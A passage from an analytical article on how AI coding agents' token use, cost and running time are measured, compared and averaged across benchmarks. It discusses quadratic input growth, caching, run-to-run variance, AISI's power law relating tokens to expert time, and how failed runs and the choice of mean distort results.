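The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. The table uses s = 5,000 and a = 2,000, with input priced at the same rates as in the refund run. It leaves out the model's output and the surcharge for storing text in the cache.

| Steps | Tokens in the last call | Total input tokens | Price without caching | Price with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
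| 25 | 53,000 | 0.7 million | $2.90 | $0.35 |
| 50 | 103,000 | 2.7 million | $10.80 | $0.93 |
| 100 | 203,000 | 10.4 million | $41.60 | $2.85 |
| 200 | 403,000 | 40.8 million | $163.20 | $9.69 |

Doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the number of tokens. The agent that takes 100 steps adds only 198,000 tokens of new material to the conversation, but the model processes 10.4 million tokens of input. A count of 10 million tokens can therefore come from a fairly modest amount of work spread over many small steps.

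Caching lowers the price of input tokens without changing how many are counted. When a call begins with text the provider has recently processed, the provider can reuse that processing and charge much less for that text. At 100 steps, this cuts the price of the input by 93%, but the logged count is still 10.4 million input tokens.

Caches also expire, so a slow test suite can raise the cost. Bai and colleagues priced the cache in their study at the rate for text stored for five minutes. If a test suite runs for six minutes, such a cache may expire before the model is called again. Reading 103,000 tokens at step 50 in the table would then cost the full price of $0.41 instead of $0.02, although the token count would be the same.

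Fan and colleagues call this growth the "token snowball". In their tests, the harness SWE-agent with Qwen3-32B made 36 calls and read 440,000 input tokens per issue, and it solved 28% of the issues. With GPT-4o-mini, it made five times as many calls (181) and read 18 times as many input tokens (8.1 million), but solved 10%. These models are old now, but input grows the same way with newer ones in any harness that resends the full history with each call.

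The formula fails when a harness shortens the conversation by summarizing or deleting old messages. A second reason to record sub-agents is that each has its own conversation, which changes how many tokens are read. One agent that takes 100 steps reads 10.4 million tokens, while two agents that take 50 steps each would read 5.4 million in total. The real saving would be smaller because both may need to read the same files, and combining their results uses more tokens.

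### Spending more without solving more

Bai and colleagues' April 2026 study is the most detailed account of how agents use tokens, covering eight models and four runs on each of 500 tasks. Agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens per task as a model answering a single coding question, and about 1,200 times as many as a model in a conversation about code. Most of the difference is input tokens. In a harness that resends the history, as the study's did, input growth is closer to quadratic, though Bai and colleagues describe it as exponential.

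For Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-read text was the largest category in every phase of the work, in both tokens and dollars, even though cached tokens are the cheapest kind. The cost of re-reading rose steadily from step to step. Sudden jumps came when the agent added something new to the conversation, such as by opening a file or running tests.

Output can still be the largest part of the bill. In the 2,700 runs of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, which used the model Kimi K3, output was only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Re-reading was very cheap because the cache supplied 96.3% of the input. In both studies, most tokens were input. Which type of token accounts for most of the cost depends on the provider's prices and how well the cache works, so an evaluator can't infer it from the total token count.

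Bai and colleagues also asked whether expensive runs succeed more often. For each task, they ranked a model's four runs from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and peaked at intermediate cost. The most expensive runs did no better, and in them agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

Bai and colleagues show that a high token count is a poor sign that an agent has done thorough work. This doesn't mean that smaller budgets make agents better, because nobody fixed in advance how many tokens these runs would use. An agent that misunderstands a bug tries one thing after another, so the misunderstanding causes both the high token count and the failure. When McFadyen and colleagues set budgets in advance, larger ones raised scores, though on some benchmarks only slightly.

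Failed runs often use the most tokens, so leaving them out understates an agent's token use. Fan and colleagues found that SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini used an average of 8.9 million tokens on failures and 1.9 million on successes. The gap depends on the agent. Bai and colleagues compared the 100 tasks that every model failed with the 230 that every model solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the failed tasks, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. A harness with a fixed procedure may not show this gap. Agentless-mini, for example, makes two calls whether or not it succeeds, and with GPT-4o-mini its failures used slightly fewer tokens than its successes.

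### How much two runs of the same task differ

Bai and colleagues report that one run can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run at the same task, and that, on average, the most expensive run costs about twice as much as the cheapest. Both can be true because the first figure is the most extreme case among 4,000 sets of four runs (eight models on 500 tasks). If a model's ratio were 2 on 499 tasks and 30 on the last one, its average would be 2.06.

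Bai and colleagues' average of "about two times" fits well with *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, which repeated each setting 15 times on five tasks. The typical spread was a factor of 1.34, meaning that about two thirds of runs should fall between the typical cost divided by 1.34 and the typical cost multiplied by 1.34. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the highest and lowest of four runs are on average about 2.06 standard deviations apart. The expected ratio between them is then 1.34 to the power of 2.06, or about 1.8.

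A ratio of 30 would be practically impossible with that spread, so it probably comes from a task on which one run ended early and another got stuck. Bai and colleagues found that runs differed more on expensive tasks. A factor of two is more useful for planning an ordinary workload, but the factor of 30 matters when setting a spending limit, because a few such runs could use up much of the budget.

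The ratio of highest to lowest also grows with the number of runs. With 15 runs instead of four, the same spread of 1.34 would give an expected ratio of 2.8. Evaluators should therefore report the spread, or at least say how many runs the ratio comes from.

This variation limits what a single run can show. If two equally efficient agents each attempt a task once, one will often use 1.5 times as many tokens as the other by chance. If each attempts it four times, their averages will typically differ by a factor of about 1.2. Averages over many tasks are even steadier. GPT-6 Astra's average time on the 50 OSWorld tasks varied by only about two seconds across five repetitions of the whole set. But on one of those tasks, cleaning up film titles in a spreadsheet, it took 97 seconds in one run and 40 in another, with full marks both times. In the faster run, it applied one formula to the whole column.

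Changing the settings can affect the cost of a run more than chance does. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, replacing a full description with a short user story raised the cost by 30% on average, and by 115% on one task. Raising Kimi K3's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the typical cost of a run from $0.12 to $0.56. Token use should be measured because agents predict it poorly. Bai and colleagues had models estimate their own token use before starting, and every model guessed too low. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never above 0.39.

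### Slow agents that use few tokens

Time and tokens can rank agents differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeliverBench*, gave seven agents 11 professional projects, such as an audit of a company's IT controls and a set of legal agreements, with 150 subtasks in total. These are not coding tasks, but the agents ran in coding harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code. The November 2026 results, averaged per project, were:

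| Model | Hours | Million tokens | Final score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.05 | 36.4 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.25 | 85.7 | 40.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2.60 | 26.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.92 | 112.9 | 60.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.92 | 27.1 | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.18 | 184.5 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.51 | 124.1 | 65.0 |

Kimi K3 took almost four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol but used a quarter fewer tokens. Each agent attempted each project only once, but Kimi was slower on all 11 projects and used fewer tokens on nine, so a few odd runs don't explain the contrast.

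Liu and colleagues don't divide the hours into generation, tools and waiting, so it's unclear why Kimi was slow. Its servers may be slow, or it may write more at each step. Writing more could add a lot to the running time but little to total tokens, because most tokens are input, which a model reads quickly, while it produces output one token at a time. Aggarwal and colleagues' results give some support to the second explanation. On OSWorld, Kimi K3 at maximum effort scored the same as GPT-6 Astra at high effort, but it generated 10,435 tokens per task to Astra's 1,593 and took 4.4 times as long.

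The DeliverBench totals follow accounting rules that other evaluators could copy. Time includes waiting for the model and running tools but excludes setup and marking. Tokens include those of any sub-agents that Liu and colleagues could identify in the logs. Cached tokens count once, as part of the input. Some providers report an input figure that already includes cached tokens, so adding the cached figure to it would count them twice. For the refund bug, such a provider would report 2.15 million input tokens, 2 million of them cached. Adding the two numbers would give 4.15 million, nearly double the true figure.

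DeliverBench also limits each subtask to four hours, and its totals leave out the overhead of earlier failed attempts and of recovery after technical faults. Leaving out this overhead is reasonable for comparing agents, but a company running the same projects would have to pay for it too.

### Why fewer tokens can cost more

A token's price depends on its type and on the model. Suppose a second agent fixes the refund bug with 500,000 uncached input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, or 600,000 in total. At the same rates as before, the input costs $2 and the output costs $2, for a total of $4. The first agent used 2,175,000 tokens and cost $1.50, so the second cost more than two and a half times as much while using about a quarter as many tokens.

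Counting only output tokens can mislead, because an agent can generate fewer of them and still take longer and cost more. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, on OSWorld at three levels of reasoning effort. It generated 1,598 output tokens per task at low effort and 4,125 at medium effort. Yet at low effort it took longer (492 seconds instead of 268), cost more ($1.40 instead of $0.59) and scored much lower. With less reasoning, the agent kept repeating actions that didn't work, so it made 56 model calls per task instead of about 33.

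Price differences between models can affect the cost of a task more than token counts do. In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both at low effort, generated almost the same number of tokens per task (1,579 and 1,564), but Astra cost $0.53 per task and Gemini $0.11. Gemini also scored slightly higher, though it took 127 seconds, compared with 90 for Astra.

### Two ways of publishing effort

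Each SWE-Effi score combines success with one measure of effort. Fan and colleagues calculate the share of issues an agent solves within each budget up to a maximum. They plot that share against the budget and measure the area under the curve, scaled so that an agent that solved everything using none of the budget would get 100%. The maximum is 2 million tokens per issue for the token score, $1 for the cost score, and 30 minutes each for the local computing time and model time scores.

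Suppose an agent solves half of its issues and needs 500,000 tokens for each success. The curve is at zero for the first quarter of the budget and at 50% for the rest, so the token score is 37.5%. If each success took 1.5 million tokens, the score would be 12.5%, although the pass rate would still be 50%.

The four scores show that the best agent depends on which resource is scarce. With Qwen3-32B, Agentless solved 48% of the issues and AutoCodeRover 38%. Agentless also scored higher on tokens, 46.7% to 37.1%. Under the budget for local computing, AutoCodeRover scored higher, 37.9% to 30.3%, because Agentless runs so many tests. However, each score depends on an arbitrary maximum budget. A success that takes 2.1 million tokens adds nothing to the token score, so a benchmark of larger tasks would need larger budgets, and its scores wouldn't be comparable with these.

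The research company Artificial Analysis reports effort separately from success. Its Coding Agent Index covers 322 tasks from three benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the November 2026 version reports five types of tokens per task (input, cache, cache-write, reasoning and output), along with wall-clock time and cost. Each reasoning setting gets its own row. Attempts that exceed the time limit score zero.

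The published cost is partly an estimate. Artificial Analysis takes the token counts from the test runs but usually applies the model's typical cache-hit rate, measured from live use, instead of the rate during the test. In the refund run, the cache supplied 93% of the input. If the typical rate were 80%, the published cost would be $2.56 instead of $1.50. Using the typical rate probably gives a better estimate of what a customer would pay, since the cache may have worked unusually well or badly during the test. To check the published cost, readers need both the token counts and the hit rate that was applied.

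Artificial Analysis leaves missing measurements out of its averages instead of counting them as zero. This is the right choice if logs go missing at random, but if they go missing mostly when long runs crash, the averages will be too low. Publishing the number of missing logs for each agent would let readers judge how serious the problem is.

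## Do tasks that take people longer cost agents more tokens?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. Bai and colleagues concluded that developers' difficulty ratings only weakly predict token use on SWE-bench Verified. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that the tokens an agent needs rise steadily with expert time. Its July paper, *More compute, more capability*, calls human time "a useful predictor" of the computation needed to see an agent succeed.

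The studies used different tasks, different human figures and different token counts:

| | Bai and colleagues | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified | 211 software tasks from METR and 78 security puzzles |
| Human figure | A time range chosen by annotators | The time a skilled person takes |
| Token figure | Average over repeated runs, including failures | Fewest tokens with which any agent solved the task |
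| Models | 8 | 20 on METR's tasks, 11 on the puzzles |
| Result | Kendall's tau of 0.32 | Power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 |

The security puzzles are "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

### A rank correlation of 0.32

Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings agree. A pair of tasks agrees if the task that takes people longer also uses more tokens. Tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it is 1 for identical orderings, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite orderings. Suppose four tasks take people 10, 20, 45 and 90 minutes, and an agent uses 0.8, 2.0, 1.5 and 3.0 million tokens on them. Of the six pairs, only the 20- and 45-minute tasks disagree, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67.

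Ratings in broad ranges make tau harder to read. Bai and colleagues merged the three issues rated at more than four hours with those rated at one to four hours, which left three groups. Two issues in the same group can neither agree nor disagree. The usual version of tau for such data is

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ √(all pairs × pairs with different ratings)

The 500 issues form 124,750 pairs, of which about 71,000 have different ratings. Because the other pairs are tied, Kendall's tau-b would only reach about 0.75 even if every issue with a longer rating used more tokens than every issue with a shorter one. If Bai and colleagues used tau-b, a value of 0.32 means that the issue with the longer rating used more tokens in about 71% of the untied pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

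Token use also overlaps between the issues with the shortest and longest time ratings. Of the issues rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% (about 13) used more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour. Of the issues rated at over an hour, 11.1% (about 5) used fewer tokens than the average issue rated under 15 minutes.

Bai and colleagues suggest that a fix that looks easy to a person can require a lot of searching, while a model may already have the knowledge to make one that looks hard. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) also write in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that token use depends only weakly on expert-rated difficulty. But they cite Bai and colleagues among their sources for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

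Tau also doesn't measure how much token use differs between issues. It would be the same whether the hard issues used 20% more tokens than the easy ones or 20 times as many, as long as the order didn't change.

### What the exponent means

AISI's result is about amounts. A power law has the form

tokens = c × (expert time)^b

If expert time is in hours, c is the number of tokens for a one-hour task. The exponent b determines how quickly token use rises as tasks get longer. If b is 1, doubling the time doubles the tokens. The table shows how token use changes when a task is ten times as long. It includes a larger version of the refund bug; the original took 45 minutes of expert time and 2.175 million tokens.

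| Exponent | Tokens for a task ten times as long | Tokens per expert hour | Refund bug scaled up to 7.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | Half as many | 10.9 million |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | The same | 21.8 million |
| 1.2 | 16 times as many | 1.6 times as many | 34.5 million |

AISI's range runs from the first row to the second. In its main text, AISI describes token needs as rising "in proportion" to human time, which is strictly true only if the exponent is 1.0. The exponent matters most when comparing tasks of very different lengths. For a task a hundred times as long, an exponent of 0.7 gives about 25 times the tokens, while an exponent of 1.0 gives 100 times.

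A person paid by the hour costs twice as much for a job that takes twice as long, and an exponent near 1 would be expected if agents behave similarly. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that agents should start out with roughly this pattern, because bigger tasks take more work. Once a task is near the limit of what a model can do, the computation needed should rise much faster. The post's example is a model that needs eight times the computation for every doubling of task length, an exponent of 3. This is a hypothesis, because the post's charts use invented data. AISI's chart can't test the steep part very well, because it shows only tasks that some agent solved, and for each one only the success that used the least computation.

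There is reason to expect a higher exponent, because when a harness resends the whole conversation at every step, total input grows with the square of the number of steps. If a task that takes people twice as long also needs twice as many steps, the exponent should be close to 2. An exponent of 1 or less therefore suggests either that steps increase more slowly than expert time or that the harness shortens the conversation. McFadyen and colleagues' harness, for example, replaced older messages with a summary whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. This limits the input to each call, so on long runs total input grows roughly in line with the number of steps.

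### Can both results be true?

The most obvious explanation for the conflicting results is that the benchmarks cover different ranges of task length. Nearly all SWE-bench Verified tasks take people between a few minutes and four hours, while METR's take from a minute or less to more than a day. Correlations are usually weaker over a narrower range, just as age predicts height very well among children from 2 to 16 but poorly within a single school class.

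A rough calculation shows that the narrow range can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the typical issues in the three groups take 7.5, 30 and 120 minutes, and the exponent is 0.7. For tau to be as low as 0.32, token use must vary so much among issues of equal length that only about two thirds of them fall within a factor of about 4 of the typical value. With that much variation, the issue that used the most tokens out of 500 would use more than 4,000 times as many as the issue that used the fewest. Bai and colleagues report a gap of about 7 million tokens between the two, so the lowest would average less than 2,000 tokens, which is hardly enough for an agent to read the bug report and one file. Token use must therefore rise more slowly across these three groups than an exponent of 0.7 implies.

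The ratings probably explain much of this. The annotators imagined an engineer who already knew the code, whereas an agent starts without that knowledge. If learning the code adds 30 minutes to every issue, the typical times become 37.5, 60 and 150 minutes, so the longest group takes only 4 times as long as the shortest instead of 16 times. With the same exponent of 0.7, a tau of 0.32 then requires token use to differ by a factor of only about 1.7 between issues of equal length. The issue that needs the fewest tokens would use between 150,000 and 200,000, which is plausible.

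The 30-minute figure is invented, so this shows only that such an explanation would be sufficient. It also predicts too little overlap between the groups. About 2% of the under-15-minute issues would exceed the average for issues of over an hour, but 6.7% actually do. Some of the difference may come from issues that the annotators put in the wrong group.

Whether token use is measured by the average run or by the successful run with the fewest tokens seems less important for how issues rank. Bai and colleagues average at least four runs for each figure. If identical runs typically differ by a factor of 1.34, as in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, averages of four differ by a factor of only about 1.16, which is too little to change the order of 500 issues much. Including failed runs might strengthen the link between token use and difficulty, since agents fail more often on hard issues and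 failed runs tend to use more tokens.

The choice greatly affects the token count, though. AISI's figure for a task comes from the successful run that used the fewest tokens, out of runs by up to 20 models. Suppose the fewest tokens an agent has used in a successful run on a task is 0.9 million, and its typical run takes 3 million. A company that capped each run at 0.9 million tokens would cut off almost all of them. The minimum helps estimate how much work a task requires, but the average is better for estimating the bill.

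Using the minimum can also distort the exponent:

- Tasks that no agent solved have no minimum. METR makes the same point about its own measure of efficiency, which is finite only if the model can reach the target score. If agents solve only the long tasks that happen to be cheap for them, the fitted exponent is too low.
- Short tasks have more successes to choose from. The cheapest of 100 runs will usually be cheaper than the cheapest of 10, which lowers the figures for short tasks and makes the exponent too high.
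- Errors in the human times flatten the fitted line. Agarwal and colleagues describe the same problem in their own data, where the number of code changes is an imprecise measure of how much work an engineer did.

Two of these three lower the exponent, so the true value could be somewhat above 1. AISI's post doesn't give enough detail to work out how large each effect is.

### A minute, an hour and a week

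In a footnote illustrating its power law, AISI says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person one minute, millions on one that would take an hour and billions on one that would take a week. These figures rise much faster than the exponent in the same footnote allows. The table starts from 1 million tokens for an hour-long task and applies both ends of AISI's range for the exponent, assuming a 40-hour working week.

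| Task length | AISI's illustration | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | Thousands | 57,000 | 17,000 |
| One hour | Millions | 1 million | 1 million |
| One week | Billions | 13 million | 40 million |

Scaling tokens in proportion to time roughly fits the figure for a minute, since 17,000 could count as "thousands", but it misses the figure for a week by a factor of at least 25. Going from a thousand tokens to a million as time increases 60-fold implies an exponent of 1.7, because 60^1.7 is about 1,000. Going from a million to a billion as time increases 40-fold implies 1.9. Even on a generous reading, where a minute uses 9,000 tokens and a week uses 2 billion, the overall exponent is 1.6. With the original round numbers, counting all 168 hours of a calendar week gives 1.5.

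AISI's own example of a long task fits the exponent better than the illustration. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Scaling that to 40 hours gives 49 million tokens with an exponent of 0.7 and 60 million with an exponent of 1.0. Doubling the task's length would have to multiply the tokens by 33 to reach a billion.

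The "billions" may come from a different kind of measurement. AISI's post also mentions MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. That is the most a model used, whereas the power law describes the fewest tokens an agent needed. If the illustration combines minimums for short tasks with maximums for long ones, it will make token use appear to rise too steeply with task length. The exponent is better for making estimates because AISI fitted it to 289 tasks.

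The footnote describes the work behind the exponent as forthcoming. The post also announces a technical paper on decomposing the curves that relate success to token budgets, which appears to be *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, ICML 2026). Its abstract covers token budgets and success but not human time, so it doesn't settle the exponent. It does report that the number of tokens needed to succeed at an individual task varies within a narrow range on a logarithmic scale. Much of the variation around AISI's line therefore probably comes from differences between tasks and between agents, and less of it from luck.

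AISI's data also show a steeper relationship that is easy to confuse with the power law. Raising the token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the leading models' time horizon only about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. This means the budget grew roughly as the time horizon raised to the power of 1.5. But the budget is a limit on every run, not the number of tokens one task needs, and the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Reaching that level of reliability takes more than one success using few tokens on each task.

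### Predicting the tokens for one task

Expert time predicts well which of two tasks will use more tokens when their lengths are very different. AISI describes the variation around its trend as significant but doesn't quantify it, so suppose that a task's token use typically differs from the trend by a factor of 3. If the typical one-hour task uses 1 million tokens, about two thirds of one-hour tasks would then use between 0.33 and 3 million. The table shows how often the longer of two tasks would use more tokens under this assumption.

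| How much longer one task is | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | 62% | 67% |
| Ten times as long | 85% | 93% |

A difference in expert time between 30 minutes and one hour is therefore weak evidence that the longer task will use more tokens, but a difference between one hour and ten hours is strong evidence.

A trial run usually gives a better estimate of a task's cost than anything known about the task beforehand. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* tested how well a simple model could predict the cost of a new task under different descriptions and reasoning settings. When the model used only data from the other four tasks, its typical error was 161%. After a single run of the new task, which cost 11 cents, the typical error fell to 36%. Ten runs reduced it only to 25%. With one trial run, a user would have to budget 1.9 times the predicted cost to cover the true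 cost in 90% of the settings.

The experiment has only five tasks, and none of its predictions used expert time, so it doesn't directly compare the two methods. The improvement still makes sense, because a trial run reflects everything about the task that affects how many tokens that particular agent uses, and the narrow variation Jorgensen and colleagues found suggests that the next successful run will use a similar number.

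Trial runs are less useful for long tasks. A complete attempt at a bug fix costs 11 cents, but a complete attempt at a project of several weeks costs as much as the job itself, and a partial one may not reach the difficult part. For such projects, expert time may be the only figure available before spending starts, even though there is the least evidence for the power law at that length.

### Predicting the tokens for a group of tasks

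Predictions for a group of tasks can be much more accurate, because the differences between tasks partly cancel out. If individual tasks typically differ from the expected value by a factor of 3, the geometric mean of 50 tasks will typically be within a factor of 1.17 of it. Only independent errors cancel out this way. If the agent uses unusually many tokens on every task, or the human times are all too short, averaging over 50 tasks won't reduce the resulting error.

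The constant c therefore has to be fitted to the agent that will do the work. It also changes as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve, and they found no clear change on the other two. A constant fitted to 2025 models will probably be too high for current models on much of this work.

The group also needs a wide range of task lengths. Within a narrower group, such as the whole software projects that agents build in *ProjDevBench* (2026), a human-based measure may be only weakly related to agent effort. Agents averaged 138 turns and 4.81 million tokens per project. The number of turns had a Spearman correlation of only 0.31 with the number of lines in the human reference solution and 0.41 with the number of files. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but the p-values imply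 that there were only about 20 projects, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. Spearman correlations also usually come out higher than Kendall's tau for the same data. Solution size is an imperfect stand-in for expert time, since a short piece of code can take days to work out.

Token use was much more strongly linked to failure. Its correlation with the score was −0.73, so agents generally did worst on the projects where they used the most tokens.

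Token use is harder to predict in everyday work than on a benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks and compared each engineer's token use with their number of commits (saved sets of code changes). For the same engineer, token use rose with commits at an exponent of only about 0.25, so a week with ten times as many commits would use 1.8 times as many tokens. Commits are a crude measure of work, which makes the exponent look smaller than it should. They also leave out much of what agents do. In a separate survey, technical staff reported using agents for research, planning or other tasks besides coding in nearly nine out of ten evaluations. An estimate based on expert time for coding tasks would not include that work.

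For a list of similar coding tasks, however, a small pilot and AISI's exponent give a usable estimate. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take an expert about four hours. It runs its agent on ten one-hour tasks of the same kind, and they use an average of 2 million tokens, including failed runs. A task four times as long should need between 2.6 times (exponent 0.7) and 4 times (exponent 1.0) as many tokens, which is 5.3 to 8 million per task, or 530 to 800 million for the whole list. The exponent describes minimum use, so applying it to averages assumes that waste grows at the same rate as necessary work. If agents fail more often on the four-hour tasks, the total will be higher. The team can check this by adding a few four-hour tasks to the pilot.

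## How should effort figures be combined across tasks?

Task lengths in coding benchmarks are so uneven that the choice of average can change a result severalfold. For example, task writers estimated how long an expert would need for each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean estimate of 206.7 minutes, and *Think Fast* reports that individual estimates range from 5 minutes to 40 hours.

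The 89 estimates total about 307 hours. A single 40-hour task accounts for 13% of that and adds 27 minutes to the mean, while a 5-minute task adds about three seconds. Without the 40-hour task, the mean would fall from 207 minutes to 182. If the task's author had guessed 20 hours for the same work, the mean would be 13 minutes lower.

Other coding benchmarks probably have a similar shape. *BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts human times from how well models perform, finds that the predicted times for SWE-bench Verified are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most are around 4 to 15 minutes, but the tail extends to 64 hours. For a log-normal distribution,

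mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. If about two thirds of the tasks are within a factor of 4 of the median, σ is 1.39 and the mean is 2.6 times the median. Three quarters of the tasks are then shorter than the "average" task.

### Four speed-ups from the same five tasks

Suppose a benchmark has five tasks, and an agent solves all of them. Times are in minutes.

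| | Expert | Agent | Expert ÷ agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Task 2 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Task 3 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Task 4 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Task 5 | 2,400 | 40 | 60 |
| Mean | 502 | 12.2 | 16 |
| Median | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The mean expert time of 502 minutes is more than eight times the length of the second-longest task, so it describes none of the five. The speed-up depends just as much on the method:

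| Method | Speed-up | Without task 5 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of totals | 41 | 5.2 | How much less time does the agent need for this whole workload? |
| Mean of ratios | 16 | 4.6 | What is the average ratio, if every task counts once? |
| Geometric mean of ratios | 7.3 | 4.3 | By what factor do the two times differ, if every task counts once? |
| Median ratio | 6 | 4.9 | What is the speed-up on a typical task? |

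The ratio of totals is the right figure for a company that has exactly these five jobs, because the agent would turn nearly 42 hours of work into one. It is an average of the five ratios, weighted by the agent's time on each task, so task 5 gets 66% of the weight. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) defends this kind of weighting. It compares a three-day program that becomes 1.05 times as fast with a three-second program that becomes three times as fast. The smaller speed-up saves more than three hours, while the larger one saves two seconds.

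The ratio of totals depends mostly on task 5, which is a weakness because long tasks tend to have the least reliable expert times. If the true expert time for task 5 were 20 hours, the ratio of totals would fall from 41 to 21, but the geometric mean would fall only from 7.3 to 6.3 and the median wouldn't change.

The mean of ratios has a worse problem, because the result depends on which time is the numerator. The agent takes 40%, 27%, 17%, 17% and 1.7% of the expert's time on the five tasks, or 20% on average, which would make it about 5 times as fast. Dividing the expert's time by the agent's on each task and averaging the results gives 16 times as fast. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) gives an example of four programs before and after a change. The mean speed-up is 2.6, the ratio of total times is 1.6, and the geometric mean shows no difference.

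The geometric mean gives the same answer in both directions. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) recommends it for combining speed-ups because the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means. In the example, 50.4 ÷ 6.9 is also 7.3. But a geometric mean doesn't correspond to any amount of time saved. Halving the agent's time on task 1 improves the geometric mean as much as halving it on task 5, although the first saves one minute and the second saves 20.

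*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) gives a rule for choosing a mean for computer benchmarks. The geometric mean is appropriate if equal percentage changes matter equally on every task, and the arithmetic mean of the times is appropriate if equal numbers of minutes matter equally. The distribution of the times shouldn't determine the choice when the aim is to compare systems, because even if times are log-normal, the agent with the lowest geometric mean may not finish the whole workload first. The distribution does matter for repeated measurements of one quantity, such as several people's times on the same task.

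### Rankings that depend on the average

The choice of average can also change which agent looks faster. In the DeliverBench results from Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a higher arithmetic mean time per project than Kimi K3 (8.2 hours against 7.9), but a lower median (5.6 against 6.4) and a lower geometric mean (5.7 against 6.0). The reversal is due to one financial due diligence project, on which DeepSeek spent 32 hours, more than a third of its total for all 11 projects. With one run per project and differences this small, the results don't establish which agent is generally faster.

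*Accelerate Bench*, in which agents make scientific programs run faster, shows the same problem with a performance score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saves a larger average share of running time than Claude Opus 5.5 (67.4% to 59.4%), but Opus has the higher geometric mean speed-up (3.94 to 3.83). A program can't save more than 100% of its running time, so going from 10 to 100 times its original speed raises a task's score only from 90% to 99%. The geometric mean gives that change as much weight as going from the original speed to 10 times as fast.

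Failures also count differently in the two scores. A failed task counts as no time saved in the first score and as a speed-up of 1 in the second, as if the user had kept the original program. Three of Opus's 32 runs count as failures because the provider's safety system stopped them. An agent's working time has no obvious default value for a failed task, so evaluators have to decide how to count it.

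### Failed runs and cost per solved task

Suppose a second agent attempts the five tasks. It solves tasks 1 and 2 in 2 and 4 minutes, the same times as the first agent, and fails the others after 5, 10 and 40 minutes. Its successful runs average 3 minutes, compared with 12.2 for the first agent. The second agent looks four times as fast because its three longer runs failed and were left out of the average, but it wasn't faster on any task.

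A plain average over all runs doesn't solve this. If the second agent had given up on each of the hard tasks after one minute, its runs would average 1.8 minutes. A failed run's time shows how long the agent tried, not how long it would have needed to succeed. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Codex with the now superseded GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 8.8 minutes per run on tasks that take experts more than 1,000 minutes on average. Dividing the expert time by the agent time gives a speed-up of over 110, but only 15% of those runs passed.

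Cost per solved task is the agent's total spending, including on failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. The same calculation works for minutes and tokens. *SkillJuror* (2026), a study of how the organization of agents' skills affects their behavior, uses it for minutes and dollars. For GPT-5.3-Codex, dividing 8.8 minutes per run by a pass rate of 0.15 gives 59 minutes per passing run. In the five-task example, the first agent needs 12.2 minutes per solved task and the second 30.5.

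*h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, uses a hypothetical example to show how much failed attempts can add to the cost of a proof. Each attempt has an 80% chance of finding a proof for $1, a 10% chance of finding one for $100 and a 10% chance of failing after spending $100. Successful attempts cost $12 on average. The average over all attempts is $20.80, and since only 90% of them succeed, each proof costs about $23.

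Failures can take far more money and time than successes. Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks*, tested 22 frameworks for building agents, and 12 of them consistently cost 0.14 to 0.18 cents per task. Another, Upsonic, cost $1,434 in one day because repeated failures to extract answers led to retries. That was enough to pay for about 900,000 tasks at the usual cost. Another, Camel, hadn't finished one of the benchmarks after 11 days. Averages that leave out such cases greatly understate how much money and time a careless choice of framework can waste.

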